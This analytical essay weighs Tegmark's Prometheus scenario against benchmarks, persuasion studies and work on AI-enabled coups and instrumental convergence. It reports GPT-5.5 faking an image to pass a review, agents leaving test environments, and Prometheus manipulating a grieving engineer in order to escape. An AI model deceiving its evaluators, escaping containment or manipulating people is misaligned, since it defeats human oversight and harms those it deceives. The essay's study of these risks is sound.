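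When the test was released in October 2025, the best system, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking from Scale Labs, the test's co-developer, with 21.25 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, almost doubled the record to 41.3 per cent. The top score doubled about four times in thirteen months, a pace that cannot last much longer, if only because the scale ends at 100.

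These results allow a version of the Omegas' first calculation for real AIs. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Opus 4.8 spend up to $50 on each project and Fable 5 up to $150. If both models had spent their full allowances, Opus 4.8, which succeeded on 8.3 per cent of projects, would have spent about $600 for every project a client accepted, and Fable 5 about $950. At an average price of about $630 per project, Opus 4.8 would roughly break even and Fable 5 would lose money. If Fable 5.2 had the same $150 allowance and spent all of it, it would spend about $360 per accepted project and earn around $1.75 for every dollar spent, not far short of the Omegas' $2.

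This is a very rough estimate. The models did not always spend their full allowance, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced lower prices than for the previous version, so the true cost is probably lower. But a few expensive projects pull the average price up, and at the more typical price of $200 even Fable 5.2 would lose money. A freelancer who failed six jobs out of ten would also soon run out of clients. Still, these projects are much harder than MTurk tasks, and in 2017 no AI could have attempted most of them.

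What clients want may also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. Tegmark's MTurk customers keep posting the same tasks while machines quietly take over the work, but real customers can see that the machines exist and change what they ask people to do.

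AI systems are still weak at making films, at least at the length the Omegas need. One of the test projects asks for a sixty-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only the recorded voiceover. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models produced smoother animation that matched the sound better, but judged that even Fable 5's version was not good enough to count as finished work. Some of the common faults would be worse in a series, where viewers who pay for each episode would expect the characters to look the same throughout. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* analysed failed projects by early systems and found that 35.7 per cent were incomplete, such as videos that stopped too soon, and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

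Newer models may have overcome some of this. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a management professor with early access to the model, describes asking it for something impressive to show his readers. On its first attempt, it made a short video with a twist ending, which he judged comparable to the work of a human expert making a film with code alone. This is one person's opinion of one short video, and a short video is much less than the dozens of series with new 45-minute episodes every day in Tegmark's story.

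Because Prometheus predicts reviews well, the Omegas trust it to judge its own films. The Center for AI Safety tried something similar when it built an AI judge to replace its human ones. The AI judge's average matched the human result for the older models used to adjust it, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so a film-maker could use one to choose between drafts, but it would be a poor guide to whether anyone would pay for the best draft.

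Running a business differs from the projects in the freelance test because nobody supplies the instructions and files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that such projects are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), their colleague at the research organisation Epoch AI, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

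AI's early attempts at shopkeeping went wrong in ways that a test of separate projects would miss. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Claude lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. With newer models and better tools, the shop later mostly stopped losing money, although people could still talk the models into bad deals. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, is a simulation in which an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months. The best model at the time averaged over $2,000, more than the one person who tried it, but even good models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered.

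Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for something more ambitious, a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with suggested prices. Someone still has to persuade the equipment sellers to subscribe, which is the sort of work the Omegas do themselves.

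## Turning money and media into political power

Within a year of opening their film site, the Omegas add free news channels worldwide, and from then on they spend much of their income on gaining influence.

### Winning trust, then using it

In the text that Nautilus printed, the news channels are free to watch and carry no advertising. The Omegas intend them to lose money and present them as a public service. The channels attract good reporters with high salaries and pay members of the public for anything newsworthy, from local corruption to a heart-warming event. Many of the stories credited to these citizen journalists come from Prometheus, which finds them by monitoring the internet in real time. This is hard to reconcile with keeping Prometheus offline. The Omegas could install a data diode, a device that physically prevents data from flowing out, so that Prometheus could only read the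 live internet. But a live feed would also show Prometheus how the world was reacting to everything it had made, which is the information it would need to plan an escape.

The Omegas can easily afford the journalism. With a tenth of the film site's $36.5 billion a year, they could pay 36,500 journalists $100,000 each, nearly as many as worked in all American newspaper newsrooms in 2017. Rivals that depend on subscriptions or advertising cannot compete with a better service that is free. Many of them sell their channels, usually to a consortium that later turns out to belong to the Omegas.

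In a country with bitter political divisions, the Omegas run a separate channel for each side, with different apparent owners. Where they can, they use proxies to buy the most influential existing channels, then gradually remove the advertisements and add their own material. In countries with censorship, they start by doing whatever the government requires. Their private slogan for this is "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth". Prometheus tells them which politicians to flatter, which they can safely expose (usually corrupt local officials) and whom to bribe.

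This is probably the most fragile part of the media plan, because all the channels depend on the same secret. A conservative who trusts a channel for being on his side would feel cheated if he learned that its owners also run the channel he hates. So would viewers in every other country with a pair of channels. Regulators in many countries ask who ultimately owns a broadcaster before they approve its sale, and anyone who takes a bribe could later confess what he learned. One well-documented leak could destroy most of the trust that the Omegas spend about two years earning.

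About two years after Prometheus's launch, the Omega Team begins using its media channels to persuade in earnest. Attentive viewers have already noticed a gentle push towards the political centre, with less scaremongering and fewer personal attacks. Now the channels run touching stories about old enemies and investigations of people who profit from stirring up conflict. Blockbuster films show nuclear war starting by accident, and documentaries explain what a nuclear winter would do to each country. Scientists who want smaller arsenals get plenty of airtime to discuss new studies, which are funded by scientific organisations that have received large donations from new technology companies.

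A critic who spotted the campaign would find most of it hard to object to, because it uses good journalism to support causes that many sensible people already favour, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. The Omegas gain politically because a country with fewer enemies has less need for a strong state.

They also sell or give away online courses on almost everything, and Prometheus adapts each course to the student's language, culture and existing knowledge. The same skill lets it make "persuasion sequences", series of videos that each change the viewer's mind a little and make them want to watch the next. To calm a conflict between two countries, for example, the Omegas release documentaries in both that give a more balanced history of it. News items then explain who on the viewers' own side benefits from the conflict and how they keep it going. Meanwhile, likeable characters from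 the other country start to appear in popular entertainment.

### Jobs, candidates and seven slogans

Over the years, robots from the Omegas' technology companies replace most workers in farming, manufacturing, transport, retail and several other industries. The companies spend a large share of their profits on hiring people for community projects, often people who lost their jobs to Omega products. Prometheus works out which jobs would do the most good for the worker and the neighbourhood at the lowest cost. Where public services are already good, these jobs are often in culture or caregiving, while in poorer regions the companies also build and run schools, clinics and housing. The companies donate generously to local politicians and make them look good for encouraging the projects, so the politicians have little reason to ask where the money comes from.

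Prometheus then selects people to groom as candidates and plans their campaigns, though almost nobody realises this. The candidates' parties support seven slogans, which the Omegas promote with the hidden purpose of weakening everyone who already has power. Tegmark says that slogans 2 to 6 erode the power of states but doesn't explain them individually, so the explanations given here for those five are partly inference.

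| Slogan | Who loses power | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Democracy | Rulers who do not need votes | The Omegas can sway voters, so they gain more say over who leads |
| 2. Tax cuts | States | Governments have less money to spend |
| 3. Government social service cuts | States | People stop relying on the government for help |
| 4. Military spending cuts | States and arms companies | Governments have less force to use against a rival |
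| 5. Free trade | States and protected local firms | Governments can no longer keep Omega products out |
| 6. Open borders | States | Governments lose control over who lives and works in the country |
| 7. Socially responsible companies | States | Companies take over services that governments provided, or should have |

The old business elite loses its power mainly in the market, because it cannot compete with companies that Prometheus advises. The slogans make this worse, since tax cuts, for instance, mostly help the Omegas' companies, which make the largest profits. Most of these companies stay off the stock market, on the grounds that shareholders would block their spending on community projects. Share prices fall as the older firms decline, which hurts both financiers and ordinary people who were counting on their pension funds. Political parties, religious groups and other traditional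 opinion leaders lose influence because they have nothing like the Omegas' media.

The programme also divides the people who might resist it. The political right now has a rival offering tax cuts and free trade. The left dislikes the cuts to public services but welcomes the smaller armies and the fall in poverty, and it struggles to defend state services when the companies provide better ones. Failing industries compete with each other for limited public bailout funds. Omega-backed candidates can then present themselves as the centre, between a greedy right and a wasteful left.

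This strategy is clever, but it would be very hard to persuade voters to accept a few of the slogans. Many voters who like tax cuts strongly oppose open borders, and a party usually loses some supporters with each unpopular promise. The Omegas could win more easily by dropping open borders, which they hardly need because their companies already operate in every country.

### What it would cost to win over the poorest half

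Polls in the story show that most voters think their lives are getting better. Tegmark's "simple mathematical explanation" is that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 per cent of the world's income before Prometheus, so the Omegas' companies could win these people's "hearts (and votes)" by sharing a modest fraction of their profits.

The figure of 4 per cent is plausible, though it may be low. The poorest half of humanity receives less than 10 per cent of global earnings, according to the World Inequality Report 2026, as cited in the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. That report adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, which raises the poorest half's share. The Omegas would be paying real dollars, so the lower, unadjusted share is the right one to use. World output in 2017 was about $80 trillion, and 4 per cent of that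 is $3.2 trillion. Divided among 3.75 billion people, that is about $850 each per year, or $2.30 a day. India's output per person was then about $2,000 a year, so many poorer Indians could well have lived on $2.30 a day.

To double these people's incomes, the Omegas would therefore have to spend about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly 90 times the film site's revenue. In 2017 the world's 500 largest companies made a combined profit of about $1.9 trillion. If the Omegas gave away a fifth of their profits, which seems a fair reading of "modest", they would have to make $16 trillion a year, a fifth of everything the world produced. Even a 20 per cent rise in incomes would cost $640 billion a year and require profits of $3.2 trillion.

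The bill could be lower because the Omegas mostly provide jobs and services rather than cash, and Prometheus is good at finding cheap projects that people value highly. If each dollar they spent was worth four to the people it helped, the equivalent of doubling incomes would cost $800 billion a year, still 22 times the film site's revenue. But roughly a quarter of the world's workers were farmers in 2017, many of them in the poorest half, and the Omegas' robots eventually take over most farming. Part of the money would only replace what these farmers used to earn.

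A global figure is also a poor basis for explaining national elections. Most of the poorest half of the world live in countries such as India, Nigeria and Bangladesh and cannot vote in the United States, Germany or Japan. In the United States, the poorer half of adults receive roughly an eighth of national income before tax, or about $2 trillion in 2017. Doubling the incomes of these Americans and their families, about 160 million people, would cost around two-thirds as much as doubling the incomes of half the world. The Omegas could buy a great deal of goodwill cheaply, but mostly outside the countries with the most money and weapons.

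None of this makes the plan impossible, since the Omegas' companies do come to dominate every area of technology. But the 4 per cent can't explain how the Omegas came to own a large part of the world economy. Sharing profits could only help them win elections after that.

### The Alliance and the last holdouts

After the election victories, an international group of companies sets up the Humanitarian Alliance, supposedly to coordinate their community projects. Nearly the whole Omega empire soon supports it. The Alliance funds education, health care and better government around the world, including in countries that the technology boom had mostly missed. Prometheus secretly ranks its projects by how much good each dollar does.

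Many people had supported a universal basic income, a payment from taxes to every citizen, as an answer to unemployment caused by machines. That movement collapses because the companies seem to be offering much the same thing. But citizens have a legal right to a basic income once it is set out in law, and the government has to pay it even to people who vote against it. The Alliance gives people work towards its own cause and can stop providing it. Many people come to depend on the Alliance and become more loyal to it than to their own governments.

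As taxes fall and governments shrink, the Alliance's budget grows until it dwarfs those of all governments combined. Governments spent about a third of world output in 2017, or $27 trillion. Even if they had halved that spending, the Alliance would need more than $13 trillion a year to overtake them. Its money comes from the profits of Omega companies, so customers fund it through prices much as they once funded governments through taxes, but they can't vote out the people in charge. More countries hold elections than before, but the governments they elect have very little left to do.

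A few dictators and others refuse to be bought and resist with violence. Tegmark says in a single sentence that coups and mass uprisings remove all of them. This may be the hardest step in the political plan. In 2017 the undemocratic states included China, Russia and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, large security services and long experience of blocking foreign media. The Omegas have no army, so they would have to recruit officers or protesters inside these countries without the security services finding out. They would also have to succeed every time, because a ruler who survived a coup would have prisoners to interrogate and would want to know who had paid them.

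### How well AI persuades people today

When *Life 3.0* came out, there was little direct evidence on whether a machine could change people's political views. There is now a good deal, mostly from experiments in which people chat with an AI by text.

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and were compared with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers estimated that a system combining all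 the best methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

A study in Nature tested the same idea on voters. David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each chat with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that the bots moved Trump supporters almost four points out of 100 towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, similar bots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points, and about one person in ten changed their answer about how they would vote that day. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Unlike the Omegas' viewers, the participants knew that the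 AI would try to persuade them.

Neither study shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports experiments with 6,923 people and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

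| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mostly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate test, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the same charity.

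These results support the Omegas' confidence that a machine could be very persuasive, and it would not have to be superintelligent. They also support the Omegas' decision to tell the truth. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, and it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to concentrate on information, down from 78 per cent with other instructions. Most of the people in the 2026 experiments could not tell. Prometheus might get its facts right, but a less capable system that tried to win arguments by making a large number of claims could easily ruin a news channel's reputation.

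The evidence is weaker for another part of the plan, personalising the argument, which added only about 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailored courses may still help people learn and keep them watching, but the tailoring would probably do little to change their politics.

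The Omegas also count on nobody else having similar tools. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o by adding a second model that chose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies. If that technology existed in the story, the parties and religious groups that the Omegas push aside could respond with persuasive models of their own.

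### From one conversation to years of television

The Omegas reach voters through films, news and courses rather than conversations. The closest equivalent to these media in the experiments was a 200-word written message. The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than the messages, so the messages moved people by about 7 points. That is still a lot, but reading a short argument about one policy is not much like watching a news channel every evening for three years.

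Much of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 study, about 40 per cent of it remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their 2026 study again that September, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

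An owner of television channels can repeat a message, but these studies did not test whether repeated persuasion adds up. Suppose that a programme moves its viewers by 10 points, that 40 per cent of any shift survives each month, and that new shifts simply add to old ones. Someone who watches one such programme a month will eventually stay between about 7 and 17 points from their original view. If they stop watching, the shift will fall to about 1 point within three months of the last programme. On these assumptions, the Omegas could keep public opinion where they wanted it only while they kept broadcasting and people kept watching. The real effect is probably more favourable to them, because the 2026 follow-up suggests that a small part of it lasts much longer. But people may also get bored with a message or start to resent it.

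The experiments may exaggerate what persuasion can do in ordinary politics, because participants were paid to take part and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, for mass persuasion, reaching people may matter more than how persuasive each message is. The Omegas are unusually well equipped to reach people and deal with opposing arguments, because they make programmes that viewers enjoy and buy up competitors, so many viewers hear both sides of an argument from the same owner.

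Such experiments also ask people about an issue the researchers have chosen. A news channel's owner chooses which issues people think about at all, and can do so without saying anything false. The Omegas may gain more by reporting on nuclear risk every night and never on who owns the news than by winning any single argument. A before-and-after question about one policy would not detect this effect.

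Studies of real channels can detect some media influence on voting. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That could decide a close election, but it is far too small to produce landslides in one country after another. But Fox News was one channel among many and had been on air for only four years. Nobody has been able to study what happens when one owner secretly controls most of the news, makes the best entertainment and also employs the viewers' neighbours.

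### Who gives Prometheus its orders

Whoever can tell Prometheus what to do eventually holds all of this power. In one variation, Tegmark supposes that the chief executive had aims like Hitler's or Stalin's and kept them to himself until he was strong enough to act. The events of the opening version could unfold unchanged until then, because a tyrant would want the same trusted channels and grateful public. Even if he started with good intentions, power might corrupt him later.

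The chief executive could begin with surveillance. The American intelligence programmes that Edward Snowden revealed aimed to record all electronic communications for possible later analysis. Prometheus could understand all of them, reading every message, listening to every call and using phone data to track nearly everyone. The government could then require everyone to wear a "security bracelet", supposedly to fight crime and help in medical emergencies. The bracelet would upload the wearer's location and conversations, punish minor offences with electric shocks, and inject a lethal poison if the wearer tried to remove it. A chief executive who didn't care about elections could skip the years of persuasion and use new weapons instead. In one of Tegmark's examples, the chief executive releases a slow-acting disease and then announces that the only cure comes from wearing the bracelet.

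The bracelet matters because it replaces human police, who sometimes refuse an order, such as one to kill every member of some group. An automated system would carry it out. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues more generally that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the government, and these people can refuse. If AI can do their work, a ruler no longer needs their consent. According to the paper's summary, the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it could happen even in an established democracy.

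Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** The head of a government or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone builds an AI that appears to serve its users but secretly serves its maker, and other people then put it to work in important places.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and they use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

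The Omegas have exclusive access to Prometheus from the first day. Their front companies employ people who don't know they work for the Omegas, such as a South Korean engineer and an Indian news editor, so the Omegas don't need to hide secret loyalties inside machines. Their reliance on these employees gives the world some protection, since the employees would probably refuse to help build a police state, and the Omegas can't order them to without revealing a good deal about themselves. But the protection weakens as the plan goes on. Robots replace most of the workers who might have gone on strike, and cuts to military spending shrink the armies that might have intervened. By the time the Alliance is running the world, the Omegas depend much less on other people's cooperation.

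The podcast interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) offers another way to divide the danger, into military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The chief executive with his own weapons belongs to the second type. The opening version is closest to the third, but the Omegas' candidates gain control by giving away the powers of government rather than adding to them, so a watchdog looking for a president who ignores courts and cancels elections might see nothing wrong.

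To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee leading projects more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of this would fail against the Omegas, because governments cannot oversee a project they take for a harmless group of dreamers, and buying from several suppliers would not help if the Omegas secretly owned them all. Rules inside the project would matter more. If Prometheus only accepted instructions that several people had approved, the chief executive could not use it alone. But he picked the whole team, so real protection would require someone from outside, and the Omegas believe that telling anyone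 outside would lead to a raid.

In one of Tegmark's variations on the story, federal agents raid the Omegas and arrest them for threatening national security, though the agents may be impostors who work for a foreign state or a competitor. Tegmark thinks it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even with the technology of 2017. A raid would be easiest in the first months, when Prometheus is still in one server room and the Omegas have few powerful friends. It would also give Prometheus to a government that already has an army and police, and so could use it to seize total control much sooner than the Omegas could.

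The new owners would also have to decide how far to trust Prometheus, as would a chief executive acting alone. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup will probably make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take power instead. The commenter's reasoning is that the plotters have to rely on the AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time.

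## The later version in which Prometheus escapes

In the opening version, Prometheus spends years doing what the Omegas ask and never tries to escape. Tegmark drops the assumption of obedience in chapter 4, where Prometheus understands the Omegas' goals but doesn't necessarily share them.

### Why it would leave

Resentment is one possible motive. A Prometheus with human-like emotions might see itself as an enslaved god and long for freedom. Tegmark accepts that a computer could have such feelings, but he doesn't rely on them, because he thinks it is a mistake to assume that an AI resembles a person. His argument needs only a goal and an ability to plan:

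1. The Omegas have programmed Prometheus to pursue a goal. Suppose the goal is to help humanity flourish, by some reasonable standard, as fast as possible.
2. The Omegas slow this down by insisting on staying in control.
3. The delay also gives other people more time to stop the plan.
4. Prometheus can therefore achieve more, and sooner, by escaping and running the project itself.
5. It will probably try to escape.

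Prometheus wants to help everyone, including the Omegas, but they are in its way, so it has a reason to escape even without malice. But this argument depends heavily on the words "as fast as possible". If the Omegas had asked for help at a pace they were comfortable with, Prometheus would have much less reason to hurry.

To persuade the reader that Prometheus would want to escape, Tegmark describes a world in which a mysterious disease has killed everyone over the age of five except one adult. A group of kindergartners has locked this adult in a prison cell and asked for help in making humanity flourish. The adult could show them how to plant food, but they won't open the cell in case they are overpowered. They can't use written instructions because they haven't learned to read. They also refuse to bring power tools into the cell to be taught how to use them, because they can't tell whether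 the adult could use the tools to get out. Tegmark bets that anyone in this position would try to escape, even someone who cared about the children, because the children would be better off with the adult free.

The comparison with an adult imprisoned by five-year-olds shows that a prisoner can have a good reason to escape without wishing the jailers harm. But the adult also has reasons that Prometheus may lack. A person in a cell is probably frightened and uncomfortable, and would want to get out even without the task. The children may well starve if nothing changes, whereas most of humanity was managing before Prometheus existed. Few people think five-year-olds should run the world, so overruling them seems harmless, but adults have a much better claim to make their own decisions. If the "reasonable" standard of flourishing includes this freedom, Prometheus would undermine its own goal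 by taking charge.

A failed escape would also be more dangerous for Prometheus than for the adult in the thought experiment, because the Omegas could erase Prometheus, while small children can't do much to an adult. Suppose Prometheus could do twice as much good if it were free, but none after a failed attempt. Trying to escape would then be worthwhile only if the chance of success were better than even. If it could do ten times as much good, anything better than one chance in ten would be enough. Tegmark's argument is therefore strongest for a machine that expects to gain a great deal from escaping and is confident it will succeed.

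Tegmark argues that Prometheus would be loyal to its goal rather than to the Omegas, even though it knows they gave it that goal. He compares this to human biology. Genes gave people a desire for sex because sex led to reproduction, but many people who understand this still use birth control, following the desire while ignoring its purpose.

The birth control comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that gratitude or obedience would come automatically. But the Omegas, unlike genes, can make obedience part of the goal. In chapter 7, Tegmark describes research with this aim. In one approach, an AI tries to satisfy its owner's wishes, which it must work out from the owner's behaviour. Such an AI should let its owner switch it off, since the owner's wish to do so suggests that it has misunderstood something. Another approach, called corrigibility, tries to build an AI that doesn't mind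 if people shut it down and change its goals. Tegmark says that nobody has yet solved these problems, so the Omegas could not count on a solution. But if they had one, the comparison would give them no reason to worry.

Tegmark also uses birth control in chapter 7, to support nearly the opposite conclusion. The goal that people program into a machine takes the place of the genes, and the machine may come to find this goal banal and look for a way around it. A machine like Prometheus, which in chapter 4 is loyal enough to its goal to break out for it, might therefore abandon the goal altogether. Either would be bad for the Omegas, but a machine that had stopped caring about human flourishing would not escape in order to promote it.

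Human beings may be a poor guide here. Tegmark writes that human behaviour has no single well-defined goal, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar point against scenarios in which one overriding goal determines everything a superintelligence does. Rationality may not settle the question either. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

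### Why it would want anything

Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world*, published in 2018, raises a more basic objection: Tegmark does not even try to explain why Prometheus wants anything. Even an extremely powerful computing tool would not necessarily have a plan of its own. The objection is reasonable as a comment on the Nautilus excerpt that the article quotes, which contains only the opening story. In that story, Prometheus carries out instructions, and Tegmark gives no account of its motives.

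Elsewhere in the book, Tegmark explains that a machine has a goal, in his sense, if it behaves in a goal-oriented way, whether or not it feels anything. Someone running from a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether the missile is conscious. Prometheus has goals in this sense because the Omegas programmed it to have them.

Other goals can follow from the ones people assign to an AI. Tegmark describes a robot whose only goal is to save as many sheep as possible from a wolf. It can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason to protect itself. It also has a reason to explore, since it may find a shorter path to the pasture, and to collect a potion that makes it run faster and a gun to shoot the wolf. Nobody programmed it to value survival or possessions. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its final goal. Omohundro argued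 in 2008 that advanced AIs would share many instrumental goals whatever their final goals were, and Bostrom developed the argument. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence.

This is a good answer to Mind Matters, because it explains how a machine could try to escape without anger or ambition. It is harder to show that it probably would. Tegmark leaves Prometheus's ultimate goal open, yet writes that its first step "clearly involved taking control of humanity".

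In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) challenges this kind of attempt to predict a plan without knowing the goal. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Freedom might likewise be useful to Prometheus but not worth the risk. Gallow also imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would have no reason to gather resources or improve itself first, because that would delay the delivery.

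Gallow then tests the claim mathematically. He supposes that nobody knows what an AI wants, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. The AI's desires give each way the world could turn out, W, a score D(W). It chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average score weighted by how likely each outcome is if it performs that act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

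If the AI has only two options, the random draw is equally likely to favour either. So without knowing what the AI wants, we can't say that it is more likely to escape than to stay.

Some preferences do become more likely when there are more options or a series of choices. Gallow finds that the AI tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or allow more choices later. For example, suppose it can keep its desires and then choose prize A or prize B, or accept new desires that will make it choose A. It keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it has a two-in-three chance of keeping them.

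But a preference for more choices is not a wish to survive or rule. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. An AI with random desires would often play, because playing opens up more possible futures. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

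This result weakens Tegmark's general claim more than his particular example, because the Omegas have not picked a goal at random. They have given Prometheus an enormous task and told it to hurry, and power would help with that far more than with fetching milk.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the older argument. He treats power as the range of outcomes that an agent can bring about, and proves that in certain kinds of choice, agents with random goals tend to prefer more of it. In many others, the options offer different kinds of power, and the theory makes no prediction. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few terrible ones, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few it likes.

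The prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it chose. Tegmark puts Prometheus in roughly this position by giving it a huge lead over everyone else. But Tarsney makes an exception for agents that already have very good prospects without seeking power. The Omegas already carry out Prometheus's plans, so it might get most of what it wants by being patient.

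An advanced AI might also care about more than one thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to show that an AI would want power enough to accept the harm to everyone else.

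Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence would need its makers to hard-code a crude goal such as curing cancer as quickly as possible. Language models already show a good understanding of morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with this sole aim, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, explaining that doing so would cause unnecessary harm. But a model can give the right answer to a direct question and still behave badly during a long task, when nobody has mentioned ethics and breaking a rule would help.

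*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that the philosophical criticisms change what kind of evidence the safety concern needs but do not remove the concern. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission. Tegmark called one such case a "canary in the coal mine" in a July interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, and said that AI systems now have goals of their own that they can pursue in the world. By his account, the agent had spent days on a task before it worked out that leaving its test environment was the best way to complete it. This fits the argument in his book quite well, because the agent's reason for leaving came from an assigned task, though leaving a test environment to finish a task is still far from trying to control humanity.

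### Three escapes

Tegmark's longest escape plot is about Steve, a junior Omega whose wife has recently died in a traffic accident. One night, while he works alone at the terminal, a simulation of her appears on the screen and speaks to him. Prometheus has built it from her videos, photographs and writing, and has chosen Steve because he seems the easiest member of the team to manipulate.

At first she asks him only to type "yes" if he is there. Then she begs him to turn on the camera so she can see him. The simulation knows little about their private life, but it learns from his reactions and steers the conversation away from what it doesn't know. She says that his colleagues would delete her if they found out, and he agrees to keep her secret. The next night he brings in her old laptop so she can recover her memories, then takes it home. Prometheus has escaped by the time he finishes watching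 a video message she left on the laptop.

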